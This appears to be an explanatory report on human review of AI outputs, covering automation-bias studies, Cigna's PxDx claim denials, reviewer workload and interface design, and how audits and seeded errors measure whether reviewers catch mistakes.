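Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Researchers often propose this to keep people from relying on a machine. It made no difference overall, and in the final block those who judged first did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65% for the other participants. Their accuracy before seeing the recommendation held steady, so some of them must have had the right answer and changed it. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI.

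*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, describes another study, in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a view. Both results could be right, because judging first helps only if the reviewer then trusts her own judgement when the AI's suggestion differs. The heart-sound trial had only 24 people in each group, and its AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems would. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is still a good reason not to rely on judging first alone.

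Experience helps to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones rated 46% correctly, which is still much worse than the experts would have done without the advice.

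The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination, an error that a reviewer can rarely see in a single output. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, followed in 2025.

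The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants still followed it as often as the others followed the fair AI. Participants favoured women when they had no AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

However, these professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants were averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias. But they overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and its bias still influenced the outcome. An organisation should therefore not take frequent overrides as evidence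 that its reviewers are catching errors.

The payment scheme may explain some of this, because participants earned money when the people they chose performed well, but not for treating applicants equally. Many employers reward recruiters in a similar way. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

### Where people and AI did well together

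The strongest favourable evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice. In the other, an AI scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

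Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that a reader missed, were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. The trial compared whole screening arrangements, so it did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected. It does show that a well-designed combination of radiologists and AI can outperform two skilled people working without AI in real clinics.

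Screening also includes a second check. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious returns for more tests before anyone decides whether to operate. A false alarm causes anxiety and takes time, but seldom produces a wrong final result. The follow-up tests, like the second referee in Nevada, let radiologists set a lower threshold for flagging a mammogram than they could otherwise justify.

In a smaller trial with 354 students in an economics course, teaching assistants decided which of an AI's comments on student essays to keep, edit or discard. According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026), they accepted 88% of the AI's judgements on the marking criteria and corrected the other 12%. Students who received this feedback improved their essays more than those whose feedback came from people alone. The difference was about the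 same as moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The assistants' catch rate is unknown because some of the judgements they accepted may have been wrong.

Specialists can also be selective about advice. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists classifying images relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, though they relied little on the AI overall. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts these dermatologists with its own participants, mostly nurses, who reviewed recommendations in short written cases. They reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations than in the correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. In signal detection terms, they had some sensitivity to errors, but their threshold for rejecting a recommendation was too high for that sensitivity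 to help much.

### Why the results differ

The best-known attempt to explain such differences is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating things, such as text. That fits the Michigan trial, where the assistants were writing feedback.

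The experiments predate most of the systems that people now review, so their averages are mainly of historical interest. Later reviews have not produced a comparable single figure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from 2026, found that ten of its 57 studies described people relying too much on AI or being biased by it. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little. Because people err in both directions, an average across studies does little to predict what will happen in a particular office.

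Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding the AI tended to improve the result when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make it worse when the AI alone was better. Suppose a physician classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly on her own and the AI classifies 96% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will be right in six of every seven disagreements, so she should usually accept its answer. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, she will be right in four of every five disagreements and should usually keep her own.

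The participants in the heart-sound trial had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and nobody told them when this stopped being true. Deferring to the AI was reasonable for anyone who believed that figure, so it would be unfair to blame their errors on laziness or inattention alone.

AI systems are now sometimes much more skilled than the people reviewing their work. Medical Economics reports a study in which OpenAI's o3, since replaced by stronger models, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A physician who overrode such a system whenever she would have chosen a different diagnosis would usually make things worse. But she can still be a useful reviewer if she is good at detecting particular mistakes. For example, she may know that the patient never took the drug on which the diagnosis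 depends.

Within a profession, AI can affect the least skilled people most, for better or worse. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, points out that a correct alert helps junior doctors most and an incorrect one can harm them most. An employer that assigns reviewing to its newest staff because the AI does the difficult part is probably choosing the wrong people.

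Reviewers do better with evidence that the AI did not use. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, found that contextual information improved their performance, but an AI's predictions did not always do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although a person and a machine looking at the same image may misread the same shadow. Agreement between them should therefore give the radiologist less confidence than a blood test that supported her reading.

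The Nevada referee has such evidence from the hearing, and the warehouse manager can get it from the leave records. The participants in the heart-sound trial had little more than the recording.

How many errors reviewers catch also depends on whether the errors are visible when they happen. Sometimes an error is obvious from the output, as when a ruling names the wrong claimant. More often, a reviewer needs to know where the system tends to fail, which an overall accuracy figure does not show. In a controlled study with 272 participants, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. It found that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. It would be more useful for the referee to know that the tool had mishandled six of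 the last twenty appeals about seasonal work than that it is right 98% of the time.

Seeing errors can also make people trust a system too little. The 2026 scoping review describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make a mistake, even though the AI was performing as well as expected. Making errors visible also does not guarantee that reviewers will correct them. The Greek teachers had the correct answers in front of them and still left much of the error in place.

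Finally, most experiments contain far more errors than a good system produces. Every mark that the teachers reviewed was wrong, as were half of the recommendations in the heart-sound trial and 12 of the 50 suggestions in the mammogram study. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. After later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed this mainly to a change of threshold, in which people who rarely find anything become quicker to conclude that nothing is there.

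A reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors when one draft in fifty is wrong than in an experiment where one in three is wrong. The reviewer may also raise fewer false alarms, which could matter more when errors are rare. Because the first effect makes review less reliable and the second makes it more reliable, an agency cannot work out its own rates from published studies. It has to measure them, for example by placing known errors among real cases.

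## Arranging the reviewer's work

Reviewers need better working conditions to catch more errors without raising more false alarms. These include a manageable number of cases, evidence they can inspect, and the freedom to disagree with the system. The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented example of how review can go wrong without these conditions.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for suspected vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, rejecting the test as not "medically necessary" in a letter signed by a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, cited internal records showing that the same doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in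 one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims through a process called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

In Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system, software compares the treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director to approve the refusal. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed in batches and saw no patient records. A former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

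Together, the doctors spend 100 hours on 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each, and would spend 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Alan Muney, the executive who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and that it had once been cheaper for Cigna to pay low-value claims than to review them. Cigna could therefore have kept paying those claims instead of adopting either expensive review or token review.

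Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx matches codes with simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", after the patient has received treatment. On its website, Cigna says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and its doctors have no incentive to refuse the rest. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, a list that does not include the patient's medical record. A doctor who signs without looking will miss the errors of any software, so it matters little here whether PxDx counts as AI.

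Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of algorithms to deny health claims. Their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its process complied. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. He let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs.

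In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Another plaintiff withdrew under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, leaving two. Later that month, both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to finish arguing by March 2027 over whether the two can represent other policyholders. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so it had not yet decided how long the doctors spent on each claim or whether that was lawful.

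### The EDPS's twelve mistaken assumptions

In September 2025 the EDPS published a list of twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. An organisation can use the list to test a review process before launch. The table pairs each assumption with a common design that relies on it.

| Mistaken assumption | A design that relies on it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A tool built on day-shift records also scores night workers |
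| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Reviewers see only the cases that the system calls uncertain |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The recommendation stands at the top of the screen |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The employer counts every signature as a human decision |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Each override needs a manager's consent |
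| People and machines work better together | Nobody compares the pair with either one alone |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Approval takes one click and rejection takes a form |
| Explanations improve oversight | The screen lists reasons for the recommendation but none against it |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | The agency knows that the tool is weak and adds a reviewer |
| Reviewers know what to do | The only instruction is "check the output" |
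| Reviewers are able to do it | One person watches a nearly faultless system all day |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Bonuses depend on the number of cases closed |

PxDx, as the former employees described it, closely matches the fourth row, because the signature was the only human part of the decision. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as its example of a poor system that relied on oversight. Watson sometimes suggested unsuitable chemotherapy. IBM assumed that oncologists would notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

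The list is less useful for deciding what to fix first, because the EDPS does not estimate how much harm each assumption does. It illustrates each assumption with a failure, but these failures often had several causes.

### Time, authority and independence

How long a check takes depends on the question. The EDPS points out that a reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer for which the AI tended to award points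 wrongly.

These were small workshops about how people experienced the task, so they cannot show how many more errors reviewers would have caught with extra time. They suggest that an employer with too many cases to review fully should tell reviewers which checks to skip, because otherwise each reviewer will make a different choice. Time is usually the most expensive safeguard, since every extra minute reduces what the AI saves. A shortage of time is easy to detect, because if reviewers typically approve a case faster than anyone could read the file, they aren't reading it. Long review times are weaker evidence that they are, because a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else.

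A reviewer with enough time also needs the authority to act on what she finds, without being penalised for it. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. If reviewers have real authority, some of their overrides will be wrong, and managers have to tolerate honest mistakes.

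A reviewer's lack of authority is hard to identify from statistics alone. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have agreed because the system was right or because they did not feel free to disagree. A better sign of missing authority is that reviewers voice doubts to colleagues about cases they have approved. Nevada could make disagreement less risky for its referees by investigating as many approved drafts as rejected ones, so that investigations no longer single out referees who object.

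Independence requires that neither the reviewer nor the manager who judges her work gains from speed. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The company may be right that they had no direct incentive to refuse claims, but pressure to work fast is enough if the quickest thing a doctor can do is confirm the software's refusal. Robodebt's targets had a similar effect.

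This evidence comes from individual cases, so nobody knows how many errors a separate reporting line would prevent. A separate line would require another manager and probably slow the work. An employer can check whether it needs one by reading its reviewers' appraisals. If the appraisals count closed cases but never mention errors found, reviewers have reason to put closing cases ahead of finding errors.

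### Access to evidence and training on known errors

Van Terheyden appealed twice. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case cannot show how often reading the full record changes the result, but Cigna told the court that its doctors would overturn a refusal if an appeal established that the test was necessary. According to ProPublica, the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

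To give reviewers the underlying records, an organisation must pay for software, allow time for reading, and expose private information to more people. It should therefore provide only the records that could reveal an error, such as the leave file for the warehouse manager. If the access log shows that reviewers approve cases without opening those records, the records are not informing their decisions. A high rate of successful appeals suggests that reviewers are getting the evidence too late.

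Training can help a reviewer know where to look. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's actual failures and how to respond to them, and cites research in which seeing failures reduced automation bias. General training about AI may help less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's erroneous advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Good training material for a Nevada referee would be a mix of old drafts, some correct and some that cited the wrong law or left out a document. Someone has to collect these and replace them when an update changes the errors the tool tends to make. A simple test is to ask reviewers what the tool usually gets wrong. If they can't say, or describe errors that an update fixed a year ago, they need new training.

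### What the screen shows, and in what order

The EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, at least when there is no hurry. This is sensible because a reviewer who hasn't seen the answer has to look at the evidence, but the heart-sound trial found no overall benefit. The reviewer also has to work through the case herself, which takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. An agency could ask for a first judgement in only some cases. Even if this doesn't improve the decisions, the agency will learn how often its reviewers abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one.

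Explanations have a mixed record too. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted to know how the AI reached its grades. The EDPS cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. But it also cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When the system recommended the wrong drug and added a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately, which suggests that an easy explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

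Explanations are probably more useful when the reviewer can check them. If the system writes "The claimant left work voluntarily", the referee has a plausible reason but no source to check. If it writes "The claimant said on page 14 that she resigned", the referee can open that page and may find that the claimant resigned because her employer had stopped paying her. Explanations like the second take more work to build, and they do not show what the system overlooked. If reviewers copy the explanation into their own reasons, it has probably replaced their judgement.

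A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the drafts scored at 90% are right. Suppose a tool scores 180 of 200 drafts at 95% and the other 20 at 60%. If both scores are calibrated, about 9 of the 180 drafts and 8 of the 20 will be wrong. A reviewer who reads only the 20 low-scoring drafts will see nearly half of the errors for a tenth of the work, but will miss the 9 in the high-scoring drafts. The EDPS recommends confidence scores but warns that many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits. An organisation should therefore keep comparing the scores with the results of past cases, because calibration can fail without any change on the screen.

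Some designers add friction, an obstacle that makes people think before they approve. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several obstacles, such as a wait before the AI's answer appeared, on 199 online participants. These reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The participants were not professionals with a day's caseload, and reviewers who meet the same obstacle many times a day may learn to click through it, as can happen when people have to approve every action an AI agent takes.

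An obstacle should therefore require something only a reader of the file could supply, such as the date the claimant left work. It should also apply equally to approval and rejection, so that approving is not easier. The EDPS adds that even the colours on a screen can lead people to accept a decision hastily. When an obstacle stops working, reviewers type the same reason each time or wait out the delay without opening a document.

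### Breaks, rotation and a second reviewer

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that the distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Breaks and rotation are meant to prevent such lapses. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to watching a display where little happens, and there is less evidence about people who read varied documents. Reviewing near-identical drafts may be more like watching such a display than reading varied documents.

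Rotation requires more trained people and more handovers. Alternating review with deciding cases from scratch is probably the most useful form of rotation, since it also gives reviewers practice. If approvals get faster and corrections rarer towards the end of a shift, the breaks are too short or too few.

A second reviewer can work in sequence, confirming or challenging the first reviewer's decision, or in parallel, without knowing that decision. Sequential review encourages reflection, but the second reviewer may just trust the first. Suppose that two reviewers each catch 70% of wrong drafts and reject 5% of correct ones, and that the agency rejects a draft if either of them objects. If they work in parallel and their mistakes are unrelated, they will catch 91% of the wrong drafts and reject nearly 10% of the correct ones. In practice they will catch fewer, because colleagues with the same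 training tend to overlook the same things.

Adding a second reviewer doubles the hours, so it makes sense to reserve one for risky cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a Swedish mammography trial used risk scores to decide which women's images got a second radiologist. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read everyone's images, though the AI's marks on the images may also have contributed to the gain. If a second reviewer almost never disagrees with the first, the organisation should check whether she is reviewing the cases herself or just approving whatever the first reviewer signed.

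### Practice without AI

Reviewers may lose the skill they need to notice errors. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, August 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection at the end of 2021. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

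The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying they were surprised that rates fell more in centres that had started with higher ones. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But a centre with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a lower one in the next, partly by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned that factors other than AI might explain the findings. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rate.

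A later trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
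|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate without AI was about the same at the end as at the beginning. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in either phase, but their result is consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors might have improved with practice anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

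AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it looked back at only six doctors. Together, the studies make skill loss a reasonable concern but not an established effect. They are also about spotting shapes on a moving image, and a referee's knowledge of the law may fade at a different rate.

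Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution, but it can harm the people whose cases serve as practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors who switch it off to stay in practice may miss growths that it would have shown them. Practising on recorded procedures or closed cases avoids this risk. In the benefits office, a referee could write a few rulings a month from old files and compare them with the final decisions. Without such exercises, a loss of skill might go unnoticed until the tool is out of service and she has to work alone.

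### Two review desks with 200 cases a day

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 200 AI-drafted decisions a day. The first gives a reviewer two minutes for every draft. The second selects a quarter of the drafts and gives reviewers ten minutes for each. Both use the tool from the confidence example, so 17 of the 200 drafts are wrong. Assume that 40% of the errors are visible in the draft, that the rest can be found only by checking the file, and that reviewers find every error their time allows.

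| | Two minutes for every case | Ten minutes for a selected quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 200 | 50 |
| Review time per day, before breaks | 6 hours 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| What reviewers can check | Names, dates, sums, and whether a cited law exists | All of these, plus missing documents and whether the law fits the facts |
| What they cannot check | Anything that requires reading the file | Anything in the other 150 cases |
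| Most errors they could find, of 17 | About 7 | About 4 if selected at random, 9 or 10 if selected by confidence score |

The second desk costs a quarter more, and whether it finds more errors than the first depends on which cases it reviews. Its 50 cases have to contain more than 40% of the errors, and a random selection would contain 25%. If it takes the 20 low-confidence drafts and 30 of the others, it reaches about 56%. But the remaining seven or eight errors will go out unreviewed, including obvious ones, such as a wrong name, that the first desk would have caught.

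The second desk is also unsuitable where the law requires a person to consider every decision. At the first desk, a reviewer would see every decision, but she could not consider the facts behind each one in two minutes. Spending ten minutes on each of the 200 cases would take 33 hours and 20 minutes a day, the work of more than four full-time reviewers. An office that cannot afford them should use the tool for fewer decisions.

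## Deciding how much to review and testing whether review works

An office with more drafts than its reviewers can read has to choose which ones to review. It also needs to know how many errors still get through, which it can measure by auditing random samples and planting known errors among the real cases.

### Sorting outputs by severity, reversibility and detectability

Suppose the benefits office uses AI for rulings, phone call summaries and appointment reminders. It can rank these outputs by how much harm an error would do (severity), whether it could undo that harm (reversibility), and whether anyone would notice the error in time without a review (detectability).

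An output can rank high on one of these and low on another. The office can pay a claimant the benefits it wrongly withheld, but it cannot give back the flat she lost in the meantime. A claimant who is given the wrong appointment time will discover the mistake when she arrives and finds the office closed. One who is overpaid has no reason to complain and may be asked to repay the money years later.

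| Output | Harm from an error | Can the office undo it? | Who would notice? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling that refuses benefits | Lost income, perhaps a lost home | Only partly | The claimant, if she knows the law | Every draft, before it goes out |
| Ruling that awards benefits | Lost public money, or a later debt for the claimant | Partly | Almost nobody | The riskiest drafts, plus a random sample |
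| Summary of a phone call | Usually small, but it may mislead a referee | Yes, while the recording exists | Perhaps nobody | A random sample |
| Appointment reminder | A wasted journey | Yes | The claimant, quickly | A small random sample |

Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis combine such judgements into a single score. They rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. The product can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. A refusal rated 9, 2 and 3 scores 54, and a phone summary rated 3, 4 and 5 scores 60, so reviewers would check the summary first. It is safer to review everything that could do severe and lasting harm, and to use scores only for ranking the rest.

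Selecting by risk works when the office can predict where the tool will fail, for example in appeals that involve two employers or a missing document. It finds more errors per hour than a random sample, but it gives a poor estimate of the tool's error rate because it picks the cases most likely to contain errors. A random sample finds few errors and is mainly useful for estimating how many there are. Neither is enough where the law requires a person to consider each decision, since the ICO does not accept spot checks as human involvement.

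### When the system is confidently wrong

Selecting drafts by the tool's confidence score works only as long as the tool tends to be unsure about the drafts it gets wrong.

Suppose the tool produces 1,000 drafts a week and marks 100 of them as uncertain. Reviewers read only those 100 and find 30 errors. Of the 900 confident drafts, 9 are wrong. Then the state changes its rule on seasonal work, and the tool, which was trained on the old rule, gets 40 more of the confident drafts wrong. Its confidence stays high because the files look like the ones it was trained on. The reviewers still find 30 errors a week, so their figures look normal, but the number of unseen errors has risen from 9 to 49.

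A random sample of the confident drafts would reveal the problem. If reviewers check 100 of the 900 each week, they will find about one error in a normal week and about five after the rule changes. The office can then read those five, notice that they all concern seasonal work, and send every such appeal to a referee until the provider fixes the tool.

To estimate the overall error rate, the office has to scale up what it found in the sample. Reviewers found five errors in 100 confident drafts, so the office can expect about 45 in all 900. Adding the 30 errors among the uncertain drafts gives 75 per 1,000, or 7.5%. Dividing the 35 errors found by the 200 drafts read would give 17.5%, which is too high because uncertain drafts are half of what reviewers read but only a tenth of what the tool produces.

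Software should choose the sample, since reviewers who pick their own files may prefer short ones. Whoever checks the sampled drafts needs the full record and more time than an ordinary review allows, because any error they miss will be counted as correct output.

### What a sample without errors can prove

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

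The same reasoning works for a sample of any size *n*. The upper bound *p* is the rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, so this shortcut is called the rule of three. If the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 30 outputs, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. With no errors in 3,000, it is about 0.1%. A single error in a sample of 300 raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

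A clean sample of 300 gives an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate might be 0.9% or 0.01%, so an office that sends out 50,000 decisions a year should prepare for anything from a handful of wrong ones to nearly 500. The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only 70% of them, the sample is equivalent to a perfect check of about 210, and the bound rises to 1.4%. The bound goes out of date as soon as the provider updates the model or a different kind of case starts to arrive.

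### Seeded errors and the fake guns in airport scanners

An audit of finished decisions shows how many errors went out, but not whether a low number is due to a good tool or good reviewers. To measure the reviewers, the office can place known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases.

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for decades, a technique called threat image projection, because real bombs and guns turn up too rarely to measure screeners' performance. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes early American software that inserted fake threats into X-ray images and recorded each screener's response, so that Federal Aviation Administration officials could judge how well security teams performed. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, report that airports typically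 project a fake threat onto 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects something, she presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, she examines the same bag again without it; otherwise, a colleague searches the bag.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken over four years by 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on the fake threats predicted how they did in the covert tests. This is good evidence that seeding measures a real skill, at least for people who search images.

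Suppose referees in the benefits office catch 35 of 50 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 70%, but with only 50 errors in the test, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

The office can now estimate how many errors remain after review. If 3% of drafts are wrong, 1,000 drafts contain 30 errors. The referees catch 21 of them, so about 9 remain in the drafts sent out. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number could plausibly be from 6 to 13.

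The office should also mix in drafts it knows are correct, so that it can measure false alarms. It needs more of these than of the incorrect drafts. If referees wrongly reject 2 of 50 correct drafts, their estimated false alarm rate is 4%, with an interval from about 1% to 13%. If 970 of every 1,000 drafts are correct, referees could wrongly reject anywhere from about 10 to 130 of them.

Judging one reviewer takes much longer than judging the whole office. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 fake threats for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is adequate for a first impression, but the textbooks they cite recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. The Spearman–Brown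 formula, which they used to predict reliability, implies about 170 fake threats for 0.8 and nearly 390 for 0.9.

A referee who reads 50 drafts a day, 3% of them seeded with errors, would need more than three months of working days to see even 100 seeded drafts. The airport's figures may not apply exactly to written rulings, but a manager who disciplines a referee for missing three out of five seeded errors may well be punishing bad luck.

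### Seeded errors that mislead or do harm

Seeded errors give a false measure of how well review works if they look different from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. Some of the fake threats seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the fake threats on average, which could overstate their ability to catch real weapons if the fakes are easier to see than well-hidden weapons.

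An office that invents its own errors can easily make them too obvious, for example by citing a law from another state. It should instead collect errors that the tool made and that reviewers or claimants later found. This collection is still biased, because it leaves out kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet, but the random audit can supply some of those.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test. Screeners told an earlier researcher that they could identify some projected images by their artificial look. A screener who is looking for signs of projection is no longer looking for weapons. In an office, reviewers might recognise test items by an old date, missing attachments, or a batch that always arrives on Monday. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its images every year.

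Covert tests showed that screeners' scores were a meaningful measure of their performance. An office can use its audit in a similar way, to check whether referees catch real errors as often as seeded ones. If referees corrected 20 real errors last month and the audit of the drafts they approved suggests they missed another 30, they caught about 40% of the real errors. If they caught 80% of the seeded errors in the same month, the seeded errors are too easy or the referees have learned to spot them.

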